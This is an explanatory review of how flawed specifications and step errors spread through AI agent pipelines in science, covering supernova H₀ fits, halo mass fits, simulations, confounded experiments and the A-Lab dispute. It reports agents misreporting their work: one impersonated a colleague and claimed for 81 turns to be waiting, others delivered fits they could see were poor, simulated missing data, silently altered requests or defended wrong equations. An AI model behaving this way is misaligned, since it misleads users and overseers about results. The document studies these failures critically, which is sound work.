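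The agent generally reported obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often did not mention that results might be cut off. The researchers built the tests around suspected faults, so the failure rate of 91 out of 198 does not estimate how often ordinary requests fail. The agent also ran on a lightweight model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and its instructions did not ask it to check for completeness. A stronger model might suspect that exactly 1,000 records is a limit rather than a total, but it could not report a field it had no way of knowing about.

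Agents' own caveats can disappear in the same way. Suppose a design agent writes in its notes that it lowered the water's speed because the request was contradictory, then enters 0.01 m/s in the simulator's input file. The simulator reads the file but not the notes. The writing agent receives a table of drag figures that doesn't explain why the speed was lowered. If a caveat has an 80% chance of surviving each hand-off, its chance of surviving five is 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

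Chemistry pipelines can have many such hand-offs. The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that convert a molecule from one file format to another, prepare it for a program that fits it into a protein, simulate its motion and reduce the simulation to a few measures of stability. It recommends testing whether the molecule is still the same after these conversions. For example, if a text description of the molecule omits the three-dimensional arrangement around an atom, a later program may have to choose between two mirror-image forms. The resulting file then specifies one form and may not show that the choice was a guess.

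### Later steps treat earlier output as fact

In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, published in BioPharma Dive, Mukherjee (2026) describes a chemistry agent that made a small mistake while checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts. The agent kept going. Mukherjee asks what happens in drug research when the next decision is based on a wrong answer.

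Researchers can measure how often a wrong intermediate result changes the final answer by planting one. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) did this with chemistry models that write out a molecule's structure while reasoning. Replacing the structure with a valid but wrong one changed 11.4% of originally correct answers to wrong ones in the model Chem-R, and 31.9% in its variant Chem-R-Faithful. Altering only the names of chemical groups in the reasoning changed 5.7% and 1.8%, respectively. So the models used the written structure, but most of their originally correct answers stayed correct. A later step in a pipeline may be more vulnerable to a wrong structure, because it may receive the structure without the original question.

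A plausible wrong value is also harder for an agent to handle than an error message. Live in the Future's *Labor & AI* describes a test in which tools failed in several ways, and every model had its lowest accuracy when the tools returned believable but wrong values. Agents reused the corrupted values in later calls 11.99% of the time, compared with 9.67% when the tool reported an error. This small difference probably doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. An error message also gives an agent a reason to try another approach.

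In one SciWorkBench task, a wrong definition affected everything calculated from it. An agent had to predict the behaviour of a type of double star from records of its active periods. It used the wrong rule for joining neighbouring records and split continuous periods into pieces. This corrupted the training labels, the times at which the stars separated and came back into contact, and the final predictions. The task included the right rule, so the agent made the error in carrying out a step, but a wrong rule in the specification would have spread in the same way. Such an error can also spread to other studies through the finished report.

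### Agents seldom go back

An intermediate result is sometimes a clear sign that an earlier choice was wrong. When researchers determine a crystal's structure from X-ray data, an implausible arrangement of atoms should make them reconsider the symmetry they assumed at the start. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often kept refining the bad structure because the program had run and produced a file. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study in which agents also ignored evidence from their own experiments in chemistry tasks, including identifying the substances in an unknown solution.

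Wang and colleagues found that the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and that the median gap between a fault entering and becoming visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the failed runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or a check flagged some deviation in 31% of all the failed runs, but the response never removed the deviation.

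In one run described from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, without ever checking whether Alex had received the message.

Wang and colleagues included only failed runs, so an agent that noticed an error, went back and succeeded would not appear in the figures. The 88% does not show how often agents in general ignore contrary evidence. They also used Claude to annotate the runs, and it rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 96 records. They then compared the steps Claude chose with human labels for the decisive mistake in 88 runs. In 37 of these, the fault Claude marked came before the decisive mistake, which fits the pattern of early faults with late consequences.

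### The error propagation rate

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, define a measure of how much one error raises the risk of another. Let eₜ be 1 if step t is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error propagation rate at a distance of k steps is

EPRₖ = P(eₜ₊ₖ = 1 | eₜ = 1) − P(eₜ₊ₖ = 1 | eₜ = 0)

EPRₖ is the risk of an error k steps after a wrong step, minus the risk k steps after a right one. If the risk three steps later is 50% after an error and 10% otherwise, EPR₃ is 0.4. The propagation attenuation coefficient measures how quickly the risk after an error fades. If the risk halves every two steps, the coefficient is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. Zeng and colleagues developed both measures for agents that act in simulated homes and in the game Minecraft, where a reference solution helps show which steps are wrong.

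Other studies measure the same effect more coarsely by comparing whole runs. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) compares runs in which a tool call failed with runs in which none did. In one test environment, five models' success rates were 19.0 to 41.6 percentage points lower in the runs with a failed call. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, succeeded in 40.2% of runs with a failed call and 62.5% of those without. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest gap, but only 1.2% of its runs had a failed call.

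If difficult tasks cause both failed calls and wrong answers, these gaps overstate how much harm the errors did. The error propagation rate has the same weakness, because a difficult task can cause errors at several steps without one leading to another. The experiment with substituted molecules is stronger evidence of causation because the researchers changed the intermediate result and kept the question the same.

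*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for how errors could build up when a model's earlier errors remain in its context and raise the risk at every later step. If e is the error rate without earlier mistakes and c is the strength of the effect, the error rate at step t is roughly e(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With e = 1% and c = 0.1, the error rate at the tenth step is about 2.4%. The formula is a qualitative guide with no fitted values, and c could be close to zero for an agent that recovers well.

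A flawed specification can leave the error propagation rate unchanged. If an evaluator compares each step with the specification, an agent that simulates the cylinder exactly as written makes no errors. To count the flaw, the evaluator would have to judge the steps against what the user needed. Every step from the simulation onwards might then count as wrong, although no agent had made a new mistake.

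### When agents recover and when a flaw surfaces

Agents often recover from errors that produce a clear message. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that, during training, read an error message and repeated the call in corrected form. The example solutions contained only successful calls, so the agent had not copied this behaviour from them. *StateMirror* (2026) studied coding agents that made calls based on false assumptions, such as that a file existed. The agents retried in 69.7% of these episodes, and when they recovered, it took a median of three steps.

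A flawed specification can produce an error message. A program may stop if a required value is missing and has no default, or if a requested file does not exist. Contradictory constraints can make an optimisation program report that there is no solution.

If nothing crashes, a flaw shows up when two steps calculate the same quantity in different ways. In the cylinder simulation, if an analysis step calculates the Reynolds number from the speed, diameter and viscosity, it gets 10,000, but the figure in the text is 100. A program can compare the two numbers if someone has set it up to do so and the earlier steps have passed the original figure along. An under-constrained problem may produce no contradiction, because the answer does fit the data, so someone has to look for other answers that fit equally well.

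An agent's skill at recovering from errors in individual steps can also hide a flaw in the task. A missing file may mean that its path contains a typo or that nobody has the data. An agent that tries to work around both problems may end up simulating the data, as one did with the missing protein measurements. In another SciWorkBench task, an agent couldn't install the standard software for extracting particle images from electron-microscope pictures. It turned to a lightweight substitute, which could produce files of roughly the right kind without doing the required analysis.

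Even when a run crashes, the user does not always find out. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which a lead agent directs several others. In 26 of them, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

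## What happens when the flawed specification is a simulation or a model fit?

A simulation or model fit usually runs to completion and returns precise numbers even when its specification is flawed. A simulator runs any valid input, and a fitting program finds the best values for whatever parameters the user lets vary. Tests in cosmology, particle physics and engineering show that AI agents, including ones that handle sound requests well, often report these numbers without flagging the flaw.

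### A cylinder without a Reynolds number

Suppose a user asks for the flow of water past a cylinder 1 cm across but gives neither a speed nor a Reynolds number. The Reynolds number is Re = UD/ν. The user has fixed the diameter D and, by choosing water, the viscosity ν, so the answer depends on the speed U that the agent chooses.

At 4 mm/s, Re = 0.004 × 0.01 / 10⁻⁶ = 40, and the wake is steady, with two symmetrical eddies behind the cylinder. At 1 cm/s, Re = 100, and the cylinder sheds vortices in a cycle of about six seconds. The drag is five to six times as large at the higher speed, and the vortices also push the cylinder from side to side. An engineer checking whether the cylinder will vibrate would get opposite answers from the two simulations.

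The solver converges at either speed, and both results would hold up on a finer mesh. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026), a study of computational fluid dynamics (CFD), found that a coding agent could complete two-dimensional simulations of flow around single obstacles and produce stable, plausible flow fields. Either speed gives such a field, so the output doesn't show that the speed was a guess. An agent is also unlikely to ask for the speed, judging by the low SCICONVBENCH scores for missing information in fluid mechanics.

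A second guess, about the type of solver, can hide the effect of guessing the speed. At Re = 100 the equations also have a steady, symmetrical solution, but it is unstable, so a real flow does not stay in it. If the agent chooses 1 cm/s and a solver that computes only steady flows, the solver can converge on that solution. The report would then show no vortices and a drag about a fifth too low.

### Why supernovae alone cannot give the Hubble constant

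The Hubble constant, H₀, is the present expansion rate of the universe, in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). Astronomers study the expansion with type Ia supernovae, which are exploding white dwarf stars. Their true peak brightness is nearly the same after some corrections, so one that looks fainter is farther away.

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which larger numbers are fainter. If m is the magnitude seen from Earth, M the magnitude the supernova would have at a standard distance, and d its distance in megaparsecs, then

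m = M + 5 log₁₀ d + 25

In a given cosmological model, d = (c/H₀) × f(z). Here c is the speed of light, z is the redshift, which shows how much the universe has expanded since the light left, and f does not depend on H₀. Substituting for d gives

m = 5 log₁₀ f(z) + [M − 5 log₁₀ H₀] + constant

M and H₀ appear only together, in the bracket. If M rises by 0.1, multiplying H₀ by 10^(0.1/5), or 1.047, leaves the bracket unchanged. Assuming that supernovae are 0.1 magnitudes fainter therefore raises H₀ from 70 to about 73.3 without changing any predicted magnitude. *Impact of the SNe Ia Magnitude Transition at 20 Mpc* (2026) also notes that rescaling H₀ compensates for any overall shift in M. Observing more supernovae of the same kind would not separate M from H₀.

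A shift of 0.1 magnitudes is large for this field. Measurements from the early universe put H₀ at about 67 or 68, while local measurements put it at about 73, and the discrepancy is the subject of a major dispute in cosmology.

To separate M from H₀, astronomers need supernovae at known distances. They use supernovae in galaxies that also contain Cepheids, pulsating stars they can use to measure the galaxy's distance. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026) describes a 2022 analysis of 42 such supernovae in 37 galaxies, which gave M = −19.253 ± 0.027 and H₀ = 73.04 ± 1.04.

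Uncalibrated supernovae are still useful, because f(z) depends on quantities such as Ω_Λ, the share of the universe's energy density that is dark energy. Researchers commonly use them in two ways, neither of which measures H₀. *Exploring Hu-Sawicki-like modified gravity with Genetic Algorithms* (2026) uses them only for relative distances and averages over the unknown offset. *Supernovae as cosmological probes* (2015) describes the other way, which is to set H₀ to a reasonable value, such as 70, and fit M.

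### How *Plausible but Wrong* tested an agent system

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) gave this supernova problem to CMBAgent, an open-source system of cooperating agents for scientific research. It was one of four research tasks, and CMBAgent attempted each task five times. Rawat and Flek also set 14 shorter computing tasks with CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe.

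Three systems attempted each computing task ten times, for a total of 420 runs: the language model GPT-4o-mini on its own, CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation, and CMBAgent with it. A run scored zero if it did not produce a sufficiently complete output file. Otherwise, its score was the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, which measured how closely the code's inputs and its output curve, respectively, matched a reference solution. The average score was about 0 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.15 for CMBAgent without the documentation, and 0.85 for CMBAgent with it.

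Without the documentation, about 47% of CMBAgent's runs produced a wrong curve from mostly correct inputs. With it, CMBAgent did nearly perfectly on most tasks but failed almost completely on two. In one of these, most runs left out a setting called raw_cl, so the code ran normally but its output was wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

Unless the user changes that setting, CAMB multiplies each value in the spectrum by ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π, where ℓ labels the angular scale, because cosmologists usually plot the spectrum that way. This factor determines the size of the error, and at ℓ = 800 it is about 102,000. In the other failed task, the agents correctly calculated a quantity at every angular scale, then replaced the whole curve with its average.

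Rawat and Flek report that the documentation does not prescribe units or later processing for these outputs. They print the prompts only for the research tasks, so it is unclear whether the agents ignored an instruction (a step error) or had an incomplete specification (an ill-posed problem). The output would be the same in either case.

For the research tasks, the score compares each estimate x with a published value x* that has uncertainty σ*:

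r = max(0, 1 − |x − x*| / 3σ*)

An exact match scores 1, and an estimate three or more published uncertainties away scores 0. Rawat and Flek also judged whether the results were physically plausible and whether the agents disclosed known problems.

### The supernova fit returned a value built into the data

The agents received a file from Union2.1, a compilation of 580 usable supernovae. Their task was to fit a standard cosmological model with "two free parameters", H₀ and Ω_Λ, quote the mean and uncertainty of each, and comment on the results. Four of the five runs finished, and their estimates of Ω_Λ averaged 0.722, compared with a published 0.720 ± 0.020. They scored 0.97, but the score covered only Ω_Λ, so the reported H₀ could not lower it.

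In the run the paper shows in detail, the agent reported H₀ = 69.99 ± 0.34 as a measurement. None of the four completed runs included a warning that supernovae alone cannot determine H₀, although the request for comments gave the agent an obvious place for one.

Rawat and Flek's explanation of this failure is partly wrong. They say the agents made an unauthorised addition to the task by treating H₀ as a free parameter. But the prompt in their appendix asks for H₀ to be free, so the agents carried out a flawed request as written. Letting H₀ vary was also sensible, because it absorbed any error in the overall offset and so protected the estimate of Ω_Λ. The mistake was to report H₀ as though the data had measured it.

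Something in the file must have fixed H₀, although they also say that the result merely reflects the prior, the range of values that the agents allowed before looking at the data. That range was 50 to 90, with every value equally likely. Its standard deviation is 40/√12, or about 11.5, which is 34 times the reported uncertainty.

The file lists distance moduli, which are differences m − M, so its makers had already subtracted a value of M. *Determining H0 using a model-independent method* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2015) explains that the makers of such a table have to choose a value of H₀ because M and H₀ cannot be separated. The makers of Union2.1 chose 70, and the agent's fit returned that value.

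The uncertainty is small because the fit combines 580 distance moduli. If each is uncertain by about 0.2 magnitudes, their average is uncertain by 0.2/√580, or about 0.008 magnitudes. That corresponds to about 0.27 km/s/Mpc in H₀, and estimating Ω_Λ at the same time makes it somewhat larger. The ±0.34 therefore shows how precisely the fit recovered the assumed 70. The agent should have been suspicious, because a measurement of H₀ with that uncertainty would have been three times as precise as the 2022 analysis with Cepheids.

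The prompt described the file's columns but did not mention the assumed H₀. The Supernova Cosmology Project's *Introduction to the SCP Union2.1 Compilation*, the web page that distributes the data, offers a "Magnitude vs. Redshift Table" for readers to use in their own cosmology fits. An expert would recognise what the table can and cannot determine, but its columns do not show this.

Wu and colleagues show that measuring H₀ with these supernovae requires distances from other sources. They combined Union2.1 with two kinds of outside distances, and the result depended on which they used. With galaxy clusters, they obtained an H₀ of about 59 or 64, depending on the assumed shape of the clusters. With a regular pattern in the spacing of galaxies, they obtained about 69. The uncertainties were between 1.8 and 3.0.

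People make the same mistake as the agents. *The Reconstruction of Constant Jerk Parameter with f(R,T) Gravity in Bianchi-I spacetime* (2023) reports H₀ = 69.7 from Union2.1 distances and 78.9 from the magnitudes in another compilation, assuming M = −19.09. A 0.27-magnitude difference in assumed brightness would explain the whole gap. *Dynamic Dark Energy Equation of State (EoS) and Hubble Constant analysis* (2019) tried several values of H₀ to see which best fit Union2.1, even though it notes that the dataset uses a constant M of about −19.31. Language models learn from papers like these, so they may treat the request as routine.

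Even a sound measurement can depend on a convention that is easy to miss. *ECH0EZ* (2026), which estimates H₀ with proper calibration, had to add 0.27 magnitudes to its nearby supernova data before comparing them with the distant supernovae, because the nearby data were released with an arbitrary offset. Without this correction, H₀ would have been about 12% lower, for example 64.5 instead of 73.

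### One galaxy, five different masses

The second under-constrained task was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 from its rotation speed at different distances from its centre. The prompt specified a standard model of the dark matter halo with two free parameters, the total mass M₂₀₀ and the concentration c, which is the halo's outer radius divided by an inner scale radius rₛ.

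Close to the centre, the model's contribution to the rotation speed v at radius r is approximately

v² ≈ 2πGρₛrₛr

where G is the gravitational constant and ρₛ sets the density. Measurements there determine only the product ρₛrₛ, so a dense, compact halo can fit about as well as a thin, extended one with a much larger total mass. Measurements farther out help to separate the two. The published analysis that Rawat and Flek use as their reference reached 22% of the halo's outer radius and gave log₁₀ M₂₀₀ = 11.97 ± 0.15, in solar masses, and c = 6.8 ± 2.0.

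All five of CMBAgent's runs finished, and their mass estimates ranged from 10^10.0 to 10^12.9 solar masses, a factor of about 800. None was within five times the published uncertainty of the reference value. Three runs also gave concentrations that Rawat and Flek call unphysical, two below 2 and one at the upper limit of the allowed range, about 30. One agent noted elongated contours in its plot, a sign that the two parameters were hard to separate, but no agent warned that its estimates were unreliable.

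The trade-off between mass and concentration cannot be the whole explanation. If all five runs had fitted the same model to the same data with the same priors, and had explored the possibilities fully, they would have reported roughly the same wide range of masses. But one reported 12.90 with an uncertainty of about 0.06, or roughly 15% in mass. The agents must have made different modelling choices, introduced errors in the code, or stopped the fit before it had explored enough.

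The prompt may have contributed by leaving out the ratio of the stars' mass to their light. The files in this collection give the stars' contribution to the rotation speed for a ratio of one, in solar units, and astronomers usually rescale that contribution. Agents that chose different ratios would have attributed different amounts of the rotation to dark matter.

### How far the results apply to current agents

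*Plausible but Wrong* is better evidence that this kind of failure happens than of how often. The study ran each task only five times, and its computing tasks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It also has no control in which the same supernova request comes with a proper calibration or a warning. The agents also did not flag problems in the two research tasks that were not deliberately under-constrained. In the task on the relation between the masses and sizes of planets, for example, two runs put the boundary between two types of planet at 118 and 203 Earth masses, neither with a caveat. The agents may therefore have been poor at reporting problems in general.

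Newer AI models might flag the supernova request, since some of them rejected every impossible problem in Yang and Wang's mechanics test. But a calculation can expose the conflict in those problems, while the supernova data fit the model well.

Simulation agents do well on many sound requests. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) lists success rates of 80–85% for two agents that set up flow simulations and 93% for one that handles heat transfer and mechanics. It also notes that most errors in those tests made the software reject the input or fail to converge, which alerted the agent to a problem. *SwarmFoam* (2026) describes another agent system for flow simulation, whose pass rate fell by 60% when its error-correcting agent was switched off. This kind of correction doesn't help with the cylinder, because that simulation produces no error at either speed.

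*HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (2026) tested an agent that turns plain-language requests into simulations of particle collisions and waits for approval before running them. The agent rejected none of the 62 valid requests and preserved the requested physics in 57 of them. Of 96 requests that should not have gone ahead, including contradictory and ambiguous ones, it stopped only 39 before the approval stage. The other 57 reached that stage in modified form. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures. A person could still catch the change at the approval stage, but only by comparing the proposed simulation with the original request.

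Agents also deliver poor fits when they have clear evidence that the fits are poor. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) had agents fit models of physical systems to experimental data. Of 47 runs on synthetic data that met the formal requirements but failed the accuracy test, 41 already missed the threshold on the data used for fitting. The task stated the noise level and asked for the size of the fitting error, so the agents could have detected the problem by dividing one by the other. Some agents missed or misjudged this comparison, but at least as many made it correctly and delivered the model anyway.

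These tasks were sound, so the failures were step errors, but the failures still weaken the case for relying on agreement between models. Some runs from different model families reached the same wrong values. Two of these runs agreed to four significant figures, although one used a model with 27.8 billion parameters and the other a model with 1.6 trillion. The study attributes the shared error to the objective the agents set for the fit rather than to a weakness of one model.

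Asking the agent whether it is sure may make matters worse. *False Summit and Silent Drift* describes agents that defended wrong governing equations with sophisticated physical arguments and responded to further prompting only with more justification. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) recommends using ordinary code, rather than a language model, for the parts of building and checking a simulation that follow fixed rules. Such code could catch a contradictory cylinder request, but it would have nothing to compare if the user never gave a Reynolds number.

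### Diagnostics that expose these flaws

The usual test for an under-constrained fit compares each parameter's range before and after the fit. If the data contain no information about a parameter, its range hardly changes. In the supernova task, this test would have wrongly suggested that the data constrained H₀, because its standard deviation shrank from 11.5 to 0.34. The test works only if the fit treats every unknown quantity as unknown, and the agents' fit treated M as known. The table shows what the equation for m implies under different assumptions about M.

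| Change to the supernova fit | Resulting H₀ |
|---|---|
| None: distances as supplied | 70.0 |
| Subtract 0.1 from every distance modulus | 73.3 |
| Add 0.1 to every distance modulus | 66.8 |
| Let M vary freely as well | Anything from 50 to 90 |

Ω_Λ and the quality of the fit are the same in every row. In the last row, H₀ has the same range after the fit as before it, which correctly shows that the data do not determine it. H₀ and M also have a correlation close to 1, so the fit can raise both together without getting worse. An agent could run all four versions in minutes.

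Checking correlations would help with the galaxy too. If mass and concentration are strongly correlated, the agent should report the combinations that fit rather than a separate value for each. A concentration at the edge of its allowed range is another warning, because the answer then depends on where the agent put the edge. Repeating the whole fit would have exposed the factor of 800, but repetition would not have revealed the assumption in the supernova task, because it was built into the distances that all the runs used.

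Conservation checks find a different group of flaws, those in the equations or numerical settings. *False Summit and Silent Drift* describes a failure in which a substance seemed to run out because the transport equations did not conserve it. Adding up how much entered, left, reacted and remained would show the loss.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example from molecular dynamics, which calculates the motion of atoms in tiny time steps. If the user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds, using 1 only wastes time, but using 3 distorts the results without crashing the program. The paper argues that only reading the simulation script can catch such silent errors. A short test run without temperature control would often catch this one too, because the total energy should then stay nearly constant, and steps that are too long tend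 to make it drift.

Checking units would catch a user who typed metres instead of centimetres only if another number in the request conflicted with the result. It would miss CAMB's factor of 100,000, because ℓ has no units and so both versions of the spectrum have the same units. Comparing one point on the curve with a published value would reveal that error.

None of these checks would show that the cylinder problem is missing a speed, since the simulation conserves mass and has consistent units at any speed. The agent would have to notice that a number in its input file came from neither the user nor the context, and then vary it. Speeds of 2, 4, 8 and 16 mm/s give Reynolds numbers of 20, 40, 80 and 160. The wake is steady in the first two simulations and sheds vortices in the others, so the agent needs to ask the user for the speed.

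## What happens when the flawed specification is an experiment?

An experiment with a flawed specification can run as smoothly as a simulation and return equally clean-looking numbers, but it is harder to redo. An agent can rerun a flow simulation at another speed in minutes, whereas repeating an experiment uses up samples, materials and time, and some experiments can't be repeated at all. Many design flaws that are easy to fix before the first measurement can't be corrected from the data afterwards.

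### A drug effect or a Monday effect

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a drug changes the level of a protein in cells. It has eight treated samples and eight controls, and it measures all the treated samples on Monday and all the controls on Tuesday. Apart from random noise, each measurement is

y = μ + τT + βB

T is 1 for a treated sample and 0 for a control, and τ is the effect of the drug. B is 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, and β is the difference the day makes, perhaps because the instrument drifted overnight or someone opened a new bottle of reagent. μ is the average for a control on Tuesday.

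In this design T and B are always equal, so the equation becomes y = μ + (τ + β)T, and the data determine only the sum τ + β. If the treated samples average 5 units higher, three explanations fit the data equally well: a drug effect of 5 with no day effect, a day effect of 5 with no drug effect, and a drug effect of 8 with a day effect of −3.

More replicates don't separate τ from β. If single measurements vary with a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n samples is 4√(2/n). That is 2 for eight samples per group and 0.4 for 200, so the 95% interval shrinks from roughly 1–9 to 4.2–5.8. Both are intervals for τ + β. If the drug does nothing (τ = 0), the larger experiment estimates β more precisely, and reading that estimate as the drug's effect is still wrong.

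Measuring half of each group on each day solves the problem with the same number of samples. The difference between treated samples and controls is then τ on both days, because β cancels. A partly unbalanced design can still estimate τ, but less precisely. If seven treated samples and one control run on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, the correlation r between T and B is 0.75. The variance of the estimated drug effect is 1/(1 − r²) times its value in the balanced design, so the agent needs about 2.3 times as many samples for the same precision. As r approaches 1, that number grows without limit.

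Software may not flag the problem. If a regression includes both columns, software can detect that they are identical. The statistics program R, for example, drops one and reports its coefficient as missing. But an agent that only compares the two group averages never needs the day column.

Before the first sample runs, the agent should therefore ask what else will differ between the groups, such as the day, instrument, plate, operator or reagent batch. If anything will, it should ask whether it can split each group evenly across those differences or assign samples at random. If it can't, perhaps because the treated samples would spoil by Tuesday, it could ask for a stable reference sample to measure on both days. This would give a separate estimate of the instrument's drift, but not of any difference in how people prepared the samples. If that is impossible too, the agent should report,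 while the samples still exist, that the experiment can't separate the drug's effect from the day's.

Agents seem to be poor at designing controlled comparisons. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in a simulated world where an agent could observe variables or set some of them, within a budget, to work out which ones directly affect an outcome. When the researchers gave a mid-range model data from controlled experiments, it found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases, compared with 9 when it had the same amount of data from experiments that left other variables free to change. When agents designed their own experiments in the simpler, linear version, they ran no controlled ones except at the largest budget, where only 15% of attempts included at least one.

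The researchers attribute 94.4% of the errors they could classify in that version to experimental design. That share may be too high, because agents often already had enough observations to find the causes by statistical adjustment but did not do so, which is partly a failure of analysis. The simulator also assigned groups at random within each experiment, so no agent could make the exact Monday–Tuesday mistake.

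### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute about an automated laboratory concerns the A-Lab, where robots make inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

The researchers took the targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. They chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, or nearly so, and that the database marked as "theoretical", meaning they were missing from the main catalogue of known crystal structures. Algorithms trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays. Software worked out which compounds were present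 by fitting calculated X-ray patterns to the measured one. If the target made up more than half of the product, the lab counted the attempt as a success. Otherwise it kept trying recipes until it succeeded or had none left.

The problem came from atomic disorder. In a disordered crystal, two or more kinds of atom share the same positions at random, instead of each kind having its own. Disorder is common in real materials but hard to compute, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. The database could therefore list an imagined ordered version of a compound as "theoretical" even if chemists had already made the disordered compound.

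In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the published X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted compounds. One example is Mg₃NiO₄, which the researchers made by regrinding and reheating one of the lab's samples. The predicted ordered crystal should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the sample's pattern had no such peak.

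The spacing of the atoms also fitted a simpler explanation, that the product was a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years. The crystal's repeating unit was 4.203 ångströms wide, compared with 4.214 for magnesium oxide and 4.172 for nickel oxide. Interpolating between the two gives about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the formula. Five other products were related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

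In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab project, had already replied to early criticism. Chemistry World (2024) reported that he posted further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better X-ray analysis, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and changed the ending of the original paper's title from "novel materials" to "inorganic materials".

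| Account | Result | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 41 of 58 targets | Described as new compounds |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | No new materials | The compound must differ from known ones, including disordered ones |
| Corrected paper, 2026 | 36 of 57 targets | An ordered or partly disordered version of a target that is new to the platform |

The last two rows can both be right, because a known disordered compound counts as a success under the corrected definition. The corrected paper also acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of its targets. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, note that other groups reached conclusions similar to Leeman's. So the record now supports the claim that the A-Lab can make many of its targets with little human help,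 but not that it discovered dozens of materials. Some readers may miss the change, because the PubMed Central copy of the paper has a summary line with the phrase "41 novel compounds".

### Which part was the specification?

One flaw in the specification was the rule for choosing targets, which treated "theoretical" as though it meant "new". Even with flawless robots and X-ray analysis, the A-Lab would have made known compounds and its makers would have counted them as discoveries. Leeman and colleagues tabulated errors for 36 products (not the same 36 as in the correction) and found no evidence of the predicted order in 24 of them.

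For some targets, the specification also relied on a measurement that could not show whether the lab had made the target. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin and antimony atoms have almost the same number of them (50 and 51). One of the Naples yellow relatives contains both elements, and its ordered and disordered forms have almost identical X-ray patterns. A good fit to the ordered form was therefore no evidence that the lab had made that form rather than the disordered one.

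Other faults were step errors. Leeman and colleagues considered the fit for 18 of the 36 products so poor that it was meaningless, often because it missed strong peaks. Better X-ray analysis would have caught these errors. The compound from the training data got onto the list through a screening mistake. This was a step error by the people who compiled the list, but it gave the robots a flawed specification.

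In eight cases, the predicted ordered structure did not fit and the researchers used a disordered version instead. They disclosed this in the paper's methods, so the repair was not strictly silent. But they still counted the compounds as successes, and a reader of the headline figure would not have known that the target had changed.

The A-Lab case doesn't show how readily a modern agent would flag such a flaw, because A-Lab had no general-purpose language model that might have identified "new" as unclear. People chose the targets and defined success, and specialised algorithms carried out the rest of the work.

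### Which drug should go forward?

A more recent study, *TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on the decisions that drug developers make before human trials. Agents received data files from a point in a drug programme and had to return a structured answer, such as which compounds to advance. Researchers at the company LatchBio tested 11 models, each in one or two harnesses, with three runs on each of 100 tasks. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Pi, passed 59.3% of its runs. The study dates from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

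The researchers then read 1,834 failed runs. Among the failures with an identifiable scientific error, 40% were errors of method and 31% were errors of calibration, meaning a threshold that was too strict or too loose. In one method error, an agent analysed a gene-editing screen without first removing the editing guides that cut at several places in the genome, so its list of essential genes contained many false hits. In one calibration error, models kept all 33 proteins that a compound bound to at all, when the data supported only the eight it bound strongly.

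None of these errors came from an ill-posed problem. Le and colleagues revised or dropped any task where reasonable analyses gave conflicting answers, and kept those whose answer the data supported. The 71% therefore applies to step errors and doesn't measure how often agents notice a flawed request.

Some of the failures do concern the framing of the question, because the agent answered a different question from the one it was given. In a task about finding new uses for cancer drugs, which no run passed, models ranked the drugs by how many kinds of cell they killed, when the answer depended on how selectively they killed. In another task, an agent analysed the wrong one of two sets of protein measurements from the same experiment. Checking the arithmetic would not expose either mistake.

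The calibration errors would also be harder to judge in a real laboratory. In the protein-binding task, a clear gap in the data separated strong binders from weak ones. Without such a gap, the right threshold depends on how many candidates the laboratory can follow up and how bad it would be to miss a strong binder. If the request doesn't give that information, the agent should ask for it.

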